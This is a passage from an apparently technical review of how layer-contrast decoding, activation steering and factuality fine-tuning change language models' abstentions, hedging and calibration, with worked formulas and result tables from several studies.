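The break-even point is approximate because the published categories overlap. For ordinary decoding at 33B, the true and informative answers, the abstentions and the false answers add up to 107%, so the judge must have rated some "I have no comment" replies as informative. Counting all of these replies as abstentions, as in the table above, raises the break-even penalty to 3.9, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.80. At either penalty, LLaMA-33B would score far below zero with or without DoLa, and a program that always declined to answer would score higher.

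Contrastive decoding instead raised abstentions at 33B, from 38.1% to 62.7%, and cut false answers by half, to 18.5%. It scored 36.7% on the paper's joint measure, well below DoLa's 49.1%. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would seem to put contrastive decoding ahead, with 18.2 points to DoLa's 5.5.

But the two joint scores aren't comparable. The 36.7% is the overall truth rate multiplied by the overall informativeness rate (81.5% × 45.0%), as are the contrastive scores at 13B and 65B. The scores for ordinary decoding and DoLa don't fit this formula, and appear to be the share of answers that were individually both true and informative. Using the table's figures, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones at 33B is 0.3 points for contrastive decoding and 4.6 for DoLa. Contrastive decoding overtakes DoLa once the penalty for a false answer is about 1.2 times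 the credit for a right one. This break-even penalty is 1.8 at 13B and 0.9 at 65B, so the choice between the methods depends on whether a wrong answer does somewhat more or less harm than a right one does good.

### Did the abstentions express uncertainty?

The prompt offered "I have no comment" as a reply, so a model could have used the phrase to follow the prompt rather than because it was unsure. Chuang and colleagues suspect this happened with contrastive decoding. LLaMA-33B follows instructions better than LLaMA-7B, so contrasting the two would amplify any reply the instructions suggest.

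The results support this suspicion. With ordinary decoding, the 33B model abstained twice as often as the 65B model, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted was about the same (39%, compared with 38% for the 65B model). With contrastive decoding, the 33B model attempted only 37% of questions and got half of those right. With DoLa, it attempted 92% and got a slightly larger share of them right. If the extra abstentions had been on questions the model didn't know, its accuracy on the rest should have been much higher.

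The paper doesn't explain why DoLa made the phrase rarer, but its analysis of layers found that predictions for words copied from the question settle by the middle of the network. If the same is true of a stock phrase from the prompt, its probability would rise little in the late layers and DoLa wouldn't boost it, which might explain the decrease.

Another possibility is the repetition penalty that Chuang and colleagues added to DoLa, which lowers the scores of words already used. If the penalty also covered words in the prompt, which include "I have no comment", it would have discouraged that answer regardless of what the layers contained. They examined the penalty's effect on two reasoning benchmarks but not on TruthfulQA.

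These results show that DoLa can remove most of a model's abstentions while the model's headline score improves, but they don't establish that DoLa suppresses real doubt. They cover only one fixed phrase, so they don't show how DoLa affects hedges such as "I think".

### Sharper probabilities, similar ranking

A more direct way to study uncertainty is to look at the probabilities themselves. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared nine decoding methods on trivia questions, summarization, translation and programming. They measured uncertainty in two ways. One is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. The other is mean token entropy, the average over an answer's tokens of

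$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. In the Olympia example, DoLa lowers entropy from 0.96 to 0.60, counting only the three words that pass the cut-off.

To test whether uncertainty identifies bad answers, Hashimoto and colleagues used the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR). The procedure rejects a model's answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under that curve, $A_\text{model}$, can then be compared with the areas for a perfect ranking and for random rejection:

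$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_\text{model} - A_\text{random}}{A_\text{perfect} - A_\text{random}}$$

(The paper prints the formula without the random term, but it reports negative values, which a plain ratio of the two areas could not produce.)

Suppose a model gives four answers that, ordered from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong and right. As the most uncertain answers are rejected one at a time, accuracy goes from 50% to 67%, 50% and 100%, an average of 67%. A perfect ranking would put both wrong answers first, giving 50%, 67%, 100% and 100%, an average of 79%. Random rejection averages 50%. Before rounding, the model's ranking beats random by 16.7 points and the perfect ranking beats it by 29.2, so the PRR is 16.7/29.2, or 0.57, which the study would report as 57.

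Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the answers, so it measures discrimination and can't detect a loss of calibration. Its advantage over AUROC is that it also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation.

On TriviaQA, switching from greedy decoding to DoLa had these effects, with PRR based on the probability of the whole answer:

| Model | Mean token entropy | PRR |
|---|---|---|
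| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.13 → 0.05 | 62.97 → 61.15 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 0.80 → 0.41 | 20.80 → 20.11 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 0.44 → 0.26 | 64.85 → 63.90 |

Entropy fell by 41% to 62%, while the ranking of good answers above bad ones got only slightly worse. The standard errors on these PRR values are between about 0.5 and 0.9, so the drops for Llama3 and Zephyr could be noise. The answers themselves hardly improved. Their word overlap with the reference answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 11.36 to 11.60 for Llama2 and from 5.75 to 5.86 for Llama3. (The scores are probably so low because chat models reply in sentences while the references are a few words long.)

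Hashimoto and colleagues call DoLa's probabilities overconfident, but they didn't measure calibration. The models were unlikely to be underconfident before DoLa was applied, because Huang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models of similar size were heavily overconfident on TriviaQA and PopQA, with calibration errors between 0.26 and 0.40. Lower entropy would help an underconfident model, but it would make an overconfident model more overconfident if its answers didn't improve.

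If the answers' ranking by confidence stays the same, a developer can repair much of this damage by adjusting the confidence scores afterwards. DoLa doesn't alter the model's weights, so a program could also use it to pick the words but take its confidence from the final layer's original probabilities. Neither remedy would restore an abstention that DoLa had replaced with a guess.

The ranking sometimes worsens more than it did in the table. DoLa lowered PRR on TriviaQA from 67.56 to 64.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.44 to 65.00 for the 14B version. When uncertainty was measured by mean token entropy, the 14B model's PRR fell further, from 66.81 to 58.94. These two models are newer than the three in the table, and one is larger, so the small losses in the table may understate the problem.

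Contrastive decoding did much more damage. For Llama2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, it nearly doubled the entropy, from 0.13 to 0.25, but PRR fell from 62.97 to 15.97 and answer quality fell by more than half. For Qwen2.5-7B, PRR dropped to −21.87, which means the model tended to be more uncertain about right answers than wrong ones. A method can therefore make a model appear less certain while making its uncertainty nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The results varied widely with the task and the choice of amateur model. On translation, contrastive decoding gave Llama2-7B-Chat its best PRR of any method.

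### Tests on newer models

Many tests of layer contrast give the model no chance to abstain or hedge. One multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, for example, compares the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of true and false answers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) uses this test on variants of DoLa that choose the early layer based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. LLaMA-7B scored 40.4 with ordinary decoding, 56.5 with DoLa and 62.8 with the best of the new variants.

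Such scores aren't good evidence about confidence either. In the original DoLa experiments, LLaMA-7B's score on this measure rose from 40.6 to 63.8, but Chuang and colleagues had left out the final step that turns DoLa's token scores into probabilities. Including that step lowered the result to 52.2, which halved the gain.

Huang and colleagues tested DoLa on confident errors in four instruction-tuned models. For each model, they used equal numbers of wrong and right answers, all with an average token probability of at least 95%. They counted an error as removed if the model corrected it, hedged or abstained. A control run with ordinary decoding also removed a few errors, so DoLa's figures need to be compared with the control's.

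| Model | Errors removed, control | Errors removed, DoLa | Abstained or hedged, DoLa | Right answers kept, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 6.2% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

DoLa removed few near-certain errors, and it almost never did so by making the model express doubt. On Qwen3-8B, it removed about 34 errors but lost 117 right answers. When prompted to hedge, the same model abstained or hedged on 74% of the near-certain errors, but it also lost 35% of its right answers.

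Kim and colleagues likewise found that inference-time methods, including a newer layer-contrast method called ActLCD, corrected almost none of the confident errors that persisted across every phrasing of the question.

The weak results point to a problem with DoLa's rationale. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises in the late layers, on the theory that those layers add facts. Huang and colleagues measured the gap between the leading token and its nearest rival at each layer of Mistral-7B. In answers that ended up near-certain, whether right or wrong, the gap stayed close to zero for about the first 85% of the layers and then widened sharply. A late rise in probability therefore doesn't distinguish a fact from a confident error, and contrasting the layers can reinforce either.

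The test included only answers that were near-certain from the start, so it can't show what DoLa does to a current model's less certain answers. Abstentions and hedges matter most in those answers, and that is where LLaMA-33B lost most of its "I have no comment" replies.

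## Experiments that shift a model's internal activations

Activation steering adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations as it writes. Researchers usually build the vector by recording activations on two sets of examples, such as true and false answers, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. This gives them a direction, and they choose how far to push the activations along it.

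DoLa removed most of a model's abstentions. The best-known steering method added some, and later experiments that steered confidence itself moved abstention both ways.

### How inference-time intervention works

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, acts on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. The method has four steps:

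1. Pair each TruthfulQA question with its true and false reference answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run each pair through the model and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe to predict from the head's output whether the answer is true. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on pairs kept out of its training, while many others did no better than chance.
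3. Keep the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, and push the head's output that way at every token the model writes.

Let $x$ be the activation entering a layer, and let $z_h$ be the output of head $h$ in that layer. With ITI, the activation after the attention step is

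$$x' = x + \sum_{h} W_h\,\bigl(z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h\bigr)$$

Without the last term, the formula describes an ordinary attention layer, in which $W_h$ converts each head's output into the form the rest of the model uses and the layer adds the results to $x$. ITI adds the direction $\theta_h$ to the head's output, scaled by a strength $\alpha$ and by $\sigma_h$, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. For heads outside the chosen set, $\theta_h$ is zero. Li and colleagues chose $\alpha = 15$, which shifts each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations.

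The added term is the same for every question, so a developer could store it in the model's weights. This also means that it carries no information about whether the model knows a particular answer. It can only make some kinds of reply more likely, and any correction has to come from knowledge the model already has.

### More truthful answers, more abstentions

ITI produced large gains on TruthfulQA in models from 2023. For Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, the last column is the joint score divided by the truthful share.

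| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 54.5% | 30.6% → 50.8% | 97% → 93% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 99% → 98% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 93% → 84% |

ITI cut Vicuna's false answers from 44% to 11% and raised its uninformative replies by about 9 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from informative replies that the automatic judge rated as true. This is a much better result than telling GPT-3 to decline when unsure, which made almost all its replies uninformative. Because ITI both raised Vicuna's joint score and reduced its errors, the improvement doesn't depend on how heavily wrong answers are penalized, whereas the comparison for DoLa on LLaMA-33B did.

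As Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B harder by raising $\alpha$, it replied "I have no comment" more often, and the joint score rose to a peak and then fell. *Steering When Necessary* (2025), which describes a later method that steers only some answers, found the same pattern in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, where steering more heads or steering them harder kept raising truthfulness and lowering informativeness.

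Greater truthfulness did not have to reduce informativeness this much. In one comparison, LLaMA-7B gave truthful answers 49.1% of the time with ITI and 49.5% of the time when the prompt included example questions and answers. The implied informativeness was 89% with ITI and 100% with the examples.

### Truth, caution or the benchmark's phrasing?

Li and colleagues trained the probes for their "truthful" directions on TruthfulQA's labels, and for some questions the benchmark's reference answer is "I have no comment". A direction from false answers to true ones would therefore point partly towards abstention even if the model had no doubts.

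The paper prints LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI. They include answers to 46 "confusion" questions, which describe an obscure person, place or thing that shares part of its name with a famous one. With ITI, the judge's rating changed from false to true on 13 of these questions, but none of the 13 new answers gives the right name. Three are abstentions. For instance, on a question whose answer is Cardiff, the model said "The city is London" without ITI and "The answer is not known" with it. Two are fragments, such as "Jennifer" for Jennifer Love Hewitt. Four are accurate remarks about the wrong person, such as a description of Donald Trump where the answer was Donald Sutherland. The other four are wrong or irrelevant.

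In other categories, ITI made real corrections. When asked what cold weather shows about global warming, the model without ITI replied that global warming is not happening. With ITI, it replied that cold weather "does not tell us anything about global warming". ITI also replaced some abstentions with answers. When asked about the best razor a man can get, the model changed its reply from "I have no comment" to "Gillette makes the best razor a man can get", so the vector does not simply make the model more cautious.

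Multiple-choice tests help separate these explanations, because a model can't abstain or change the subject. Li and colleagues tested the same vectors on other benchmarks and found that LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Caution alone can't explain those gains. On TruthfulQA, though, multiple-choice accuracy only rose from 25.7% to 25.9%, while the share of truthful written answers in the same experiment rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. The multiple-choice test is stricter, since the model must rank the true answer above every false one, but the difference suggests that much of the gain in written answers came from the model giving different kinds of replies.

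The vector is best described as pointing towards whatever TruthfulQA marks as true, which includes some facts, some abstentions and some safe but irrelevant statements. Li and colleagues found that ITI tended to increase abstention, but they did not measure hedges or calibration, so their results do not show whether the added abstentions were on questions where the model was unsure.

### Steering confidence directly

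In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model's internal confidence causes it to answer or abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

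The researchers built the vector from the difference in the model's activations between 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 where it only slightly preferred answering. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference reflected confidence rather than accuracy. On 500 new questions, they added or subtracted the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The table gives the results per 100 questions at the two extremes of steering.

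| Direction of steering | Abstentions | Right | Wrong | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5 | 20 | 14 | 59.2% |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0 | 50 | 43 | 53.7% |

At the confident extreme, the model attempted about 60 more questions per 100 than at the other extreme, and it got about half of them right. That is twice the rate of random guessing, so the model had abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly. But it also gave three times as many wrong answers. The confident model scores higher only if a wrong answer loses no more points than a right one gains, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.5.

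The experiment shows that changing this internal state changes whether the model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is partly built into their measure of confidence, which subtracts the probability of the abstention option, because the model abstains when that option is the most probable. Their evidence from GPT-4o is less circular because they measured its confidence before offering any chance to abstain. When that confidence was 10 points higher, the model was about 12 points less likely to abstain later. This is only a correlation, but confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty or topic did.

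Confidence in this sense is a poor predictor of correctness. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Steering therefore changed an internal signal that controls whether the model answers but is only loosely related to whether its answer is right.

### Stated confidence and commitment

A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), tested whether a model's stated confidence has the same weakness. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran could then measure how well the rating predicted that choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

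Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities had no such gap.

A gap could arise even if the ratings tracked only the truth. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some cutoff, the ratings will perfectly predict which answers it withholds, but they will still be an imperfect guide to which answers are correct. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could predict, using those probabilities as a stand-in for the model's evidence. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The ratings therefore reflected a readiness to stand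 by the answer as well as the evidence for it. The test is less convincing for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer token is a poor measure of their evidence.

The two signals were also separate inside the model. Right after Gemma 4 31B answered, before it saw the second prompt, one probe predicted its later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. Kumaran then isolated the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probabilities. Steering against that part made the model withhold more answers.

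These vectors probably encode more than hedging phrases. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) built similar vectors from answers a few tokens long and checked that no answer contained words such as "maybe" or "probably".

If a model's readiness to answer and its correctness are nearly independent directions in its activations, an intervention can make the model sound surer and answer more often without making it more accurate. Researchers can also use this independence to lower a model's expressed confidence without changing its answers, and three groups have done so by steering activations.

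### Adding hedges where the model is unsure

Ji and colleagues steered along their direction for hedging, but only on answers that a detector had flagged as likely errors, and with a strength that depended on the question:

$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\bigl(\text{SU}(x) - \text{VU}(x),\ 0,\ \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

SU is semantic uncertainty, or how much the model's repeated answers differ in meaning, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. VU is verbal uncertainty, or how much doubt the wording expresses, as rated by another language model. The clip function keeps the strength between zero and a maximum. The method pushes strongly towards doubt when the answers differ in meaning but sound certain, and not at all when they already hedge enough. Because the strength can't be negative, the method never removes a needless hedge. It also does little about an error the model repeats every time, since semantic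 uncertainty is then close to zero.

The table gives averages over three sets of short factual questions. Before steering, the models almost never hedged an answer without refusing outright.

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 0% → 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 0% → 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
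| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 0% → 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 0% → 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the method removed about five confident errors for each right answer it lost. Ji and colleagues wanted nuanced wording instead of refusals, but two-thirds of the drop in this model's confident errors came from questions it no longer answered wrongly, mostly because it now abstained. On PopQA, the correlation between how much the model hedged and how inconsistent its answers were rose from 0.05 to 0.34.

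Part of the benefit came from disturbing the model at the right moment. When Ji and colleagues replaced their vector with a random one of the same strength, Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors on TriviaQA still fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real vector. The real vector did much better than the random one on the other two datasets. On PopQA, for example, the real vector cut confident errors from 33.7% to 21.6%, while the random one cut them only to 28.8%.

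### Suppressing overconfidence, and going too far

In *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a model answered a question, then rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99 in a second step. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct answer and asked for the rating again. In many cases the rating dropped sharply, meaning the model had been more confident in the wrong answer than in the correct one. The researchers averaged the change in activations over these cases to get an overconfidence direction. They then subtracted a multiple $\alpha$ of it at ten components of the model during the rating step, which left the answers unchanged.

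The effect of strength is clearest for Qwen2.5-3B on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. The last two rows are calculated for comparison, using the model's accuracy of 20.3%.

| Strength $\alpha$ | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.485 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| 0.6 | 0.103 | 0.159 |
| 0.7 | 0.142 | 0.174 |
| 0.8 | 0.201 | 0.204 |
| *States 0% for every answer* | *0.203* | *0.203* |
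| *States 20.3% for every answer* | *0.000* | *0.162* |

Calibration improved up to a steering strength of 0.6 and then got worse. At 0.8, both scores nearly matched those of a model that rates every answer at 0%, so the steering had probably changed the model from overconfident to underconfident across all its answers. The best strength was 0.5 or 0.6 in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU was one exception. Its ECE was 0.171 without steering and was still falling at a strength of 0.8, where it reached 0.074.

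Steering corrected the average level of confidence, but even at the best setting a reader still couldn't tell which fifth of the answers to trust. The Brier score was 0.159, hardly better than the 0.162 a program would get by attaching "20.3%" to every answer. A control experiment suggests why. When Zhao and colleagues swapped in a different wrong answer instead of the correct one, their internal measure of confidence fell by nearly as much (7.7 points, against 8.5), and the same ten components were responsible. Those components seem to respond to whether the answer is the model's own rather than whether it is right.

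A developer who only needs a better average level of confidence has simpler options, such as Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a curve from stated confidence to accuracy. It gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report. They present steering as evidence about the mechanism, not as a better calibrator.

### Setting the strength for each question

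Steering at a single strength lowers confidence on right and wrong answers alike. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, instead chose a strength for each question, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A probe used the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict how often the model would answer that question correctly. On separate questions, they had measured how much confidence the model stated at each steering strength. They used those measurements to choose the strength that should make the model state a confidence equal to the probe's prediction.

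On MATH, a set of competition problems, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures compare the average of 50 confidence statements with the share of 50 separate attempts that were right, so a single statement would give a user a noisier signal. The probe already outputs an estimate, so software could show that number to the user without steering the model.

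Miao and Ungar conclude that models encode how likely they are to be right, but that the models' stated confidence does not reflect it. Like Kumaran, they found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly at right angles. But their probe tracked accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.80 in one Qwen model, whereas the correctness probes on Gemma were weak. The type of question may explain this difference. Hard maths problems often show signs of difficulty, but an obscure fact the model has wrong may be indistinguishable from one it has right.

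The design runs the two tasks separately, which avoids a trade-off between accuracy and honest confidence. When Miao and Ungar steered confidence while the model solved the problem, stronger steering made its solutions less accurate. In that setting, the directions for confidence and accuracy were no longer independent. They were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63 at one layer (−1 would mean exactly opposite).

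### Why the side effects differ

None of these experiments shows a steering method that makes a model more factual by removing honest uncertainty. ITI reduced false answers and added abstentions. The high-confidence vector, which was not designed to reduce errors, removed abstentions and added errors. The side effect depended on what the researchers contrasted to build the vector and how strongly they applied it.

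A vector's name doesn't reliably indicate what it will do. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) built abstention vectors in Qwen3-4B in two ways, from matched pairs of queries that differed in one element and from pairs drawn from separate sources. The vectors from matched pairs had consistently stronger effects, both in adding abstentions and in removing them. Random vectors had no effect in this experiment, though they did in Ji and colleagues' experiment. A developer who steers a model towards "truth" therefore has to measure how that particular vector affects abstentions, hedges and calibration at the strength they plan to use.

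## Experiments with fine-tuning on examples and preferences

Decoding methods and steering can only use what a model has already learned. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can add facts and also teach the model when to answer and how certain to sound. Fine-tuning for accuracy may change all three at once, and their effects can't be separated by counting only right and wrong claims.

### How the two kinds of training work

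Supervised fine-tuning gives the model questions with target answers and raises the probability of each target. For a question $x$ and a target of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss has no term for whether the model knew the answer. Suppose the target is the single token "1869". The loss is 0.51 if the model already gives that token a probability of 60%, and 3.00 if it gives it 5%. Training therefore pushes hardest towards the answers the model finds least likely. If the target contains no hedge, the model also learns to state such answers without one.

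Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

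The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63. It keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, but never reaches zero.

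DPO reinforces any feature that tends to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. That could be truth, but it could also be brevity or the absence of hedges.

### Preferences built from fact checks

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to make 7-billion-parameter Llama models write more accurate biographies and medical answers. They built the preference pairs automatically:

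1. Sample ten answers to each biography prompt and six to each medical question.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims.
3. Have a smaller model check each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.
4. Pair up the answers to each prompt and prefer the higher-scoring one, discarding ties.

A second version needs no Wikipedia articles. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from Llama-1-7B, and scores the claim by how often the most common answer appears. If 70% of the samples give 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year and 30% give 1953, the score is 0.70. This favours topics on which the model is consistent, even if it is consistently wrong, so a false year that appears in 95% of samples would score 0.95.

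The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer.

| Model and task | Before DPO | DPO on fact checks | DPO on the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.5 right, 6.5 wrong | 14.5 right, 3.7 wrong | 9.7 right, 2.4 wrong |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.0 right, 6.9 wrong | 12.6 right, 4.2 wrong | 11.5 right, 5.6 wrong |
| Llama-2, biographies | 13.5 right, 6.5 wrong | 19.3 right, 2.8 wrong | 11.7 right, 3.5 wrong |
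| Llama-2, medical | 10.7 right, 6.2 wrong | 13.3 right, 3.0 wrong | 12.9 right, 5.3 wrong |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 21.4 right, 6.3 wrong | 20.0 right, 4.4 wrong | 19.1 right, 5.0 wrong |
| Llama-2-Chat, medical | 9.6 right, 6.7 wrong | 11.9 right, 6.2 wrong | 12.6 right, 7.2 wrong |

The version based on fact checks reduced wrong claims in all six cases and increased right claims in five. Human raters who checked 25 answers per model also found a large gain in accuracy. The confidence-based version did less well. It cut Llama-1's biographies from 20 claims to 12, removing about as many right claims as wrong ones.

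A model that leaves out a doubtful claim avoids an error, but unlike a hedge or an abstention, the omission doesn't tell the reader that the model was unsure. Later researchers have tried to stop models from gaining accuracy by writing less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), for example, uses a preference pair only if the two answers differ in length by no more than 10%.

Tian and colleagues did not measure hedging, abstention or calibration after tuning. The second version of their method assumes that the untuned model's confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but they did not test whether this remained true of the tuned models. DPO could have made hedges rarer, because if a model tends to hedge the claims it gets wrong, the rejected answers in the training pairs will contain more hedges than the preferred ones.

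These models may have rarely hedged even before they were tuned for factuality. The paper includes biographies of the film-maker Greta Gerwig by three versions of Llama-1, and none contains a hedge. The biography from the version tuned on fact checks still includes the false claim that she was nominated for an Oscar for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but did not act in.

DPO can increase false statements when it uses preferences that don't account for accuracy. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), standard DPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's hallucination rate from 11% to 15% on a set of general instructions, while a version that took factual accuracy into account consistently lowered the rate across models.

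### Training on facts a model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model less honest even if every target answer is true. When the model doesn't know the fact in a target answer, training on that answer teaches it to give specific answers to unfamiliar questions. It then does the same for other questions, where the fact it was trained on is of little use. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence for this account, in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data were answered.

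Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test in *ConfRAG*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on simple factual questions, always using the true answer as the target, even where the model had answered wrongly before. They prompted the model, both with and without this training, to answer only if it was confident.

| Benchmark | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (same kind of question as in training) | 47.0% → 48.0% | 26.8% → 2.8% | 26.2% → 49.2% |
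| IMDB (films) | 40.7% → 41.2% | 36.2% → 4.3% | 23.2% → 54.5% |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 16.8% → 17.8% | 48.0% → 13.7% | 35.2% → 68.4% |
| CRAG (simple and multi-step questions) | 57.5% → 53.7% | 22.3% → 14.2% | 20.2% → 32.1% |

On DBpedia, abstentions fell by 24 points, wrong answers rose by 23 and right answers rose by one. A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would have seen a small improvement on three of the four benchmarks. The model abstained less often and also made more errors, so it didn't trade uncertainty for factuality. But the result shows how easily fine-tuning on true statements can remove abstentions.

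Forgetting may cause some of the errors too. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats hallucinations from fine-tuning as a loss of facts the model used to know. Its experiments train a model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, then test it on known facts left out of the training set. Forgetting would add errors on questions the model once answered correctly, while a habit of guessing would add them on questions where it should have abstained. In the table, correct answers hardly fell except on CRAG, so guessing fits these results better.

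### Truthfulness against informativeness

Developers often fine-tune models on detailed answers by human experts, which contain many obscure facts. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of removing those facts. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on two sets of human-written answers, LFRQA and LIMA.

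Wu and colleagues first split each training answer into claims and estimated how unsure the untuned model was of each. For every token in a claim, the estimate measures what share of the probability of the model's likely alternatives goes to words that keep the claim's meaning rather than contradict it. They counted the most uncertain quarter of claims as unfamiliar. Their first method, UNITcut, removes these claims and has another model rewrite the rest as a fluent answer.

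They tested the tuned models on 500 biographies and on descriptions of 500 people, places and things from a benchmark called WildHalu. Truthfulness is the share of claims that an automatic fact check found to be true. To measure informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model tuned on LIMA alone, without considering whether the answers were true. The informativeness score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties. The results below are for training on all of LFRQA.

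| Model and test | Truthfulness, all claims → unfamiliar claims removed | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 50.2% → 70.5% | 15.6 → 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildHalu | 73.8% → 88.9% | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, biographies | 49.6% → 54.4% | 47.5 → 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildHalu | 80.6% → 83.1% | 39.9 → 45.2 |

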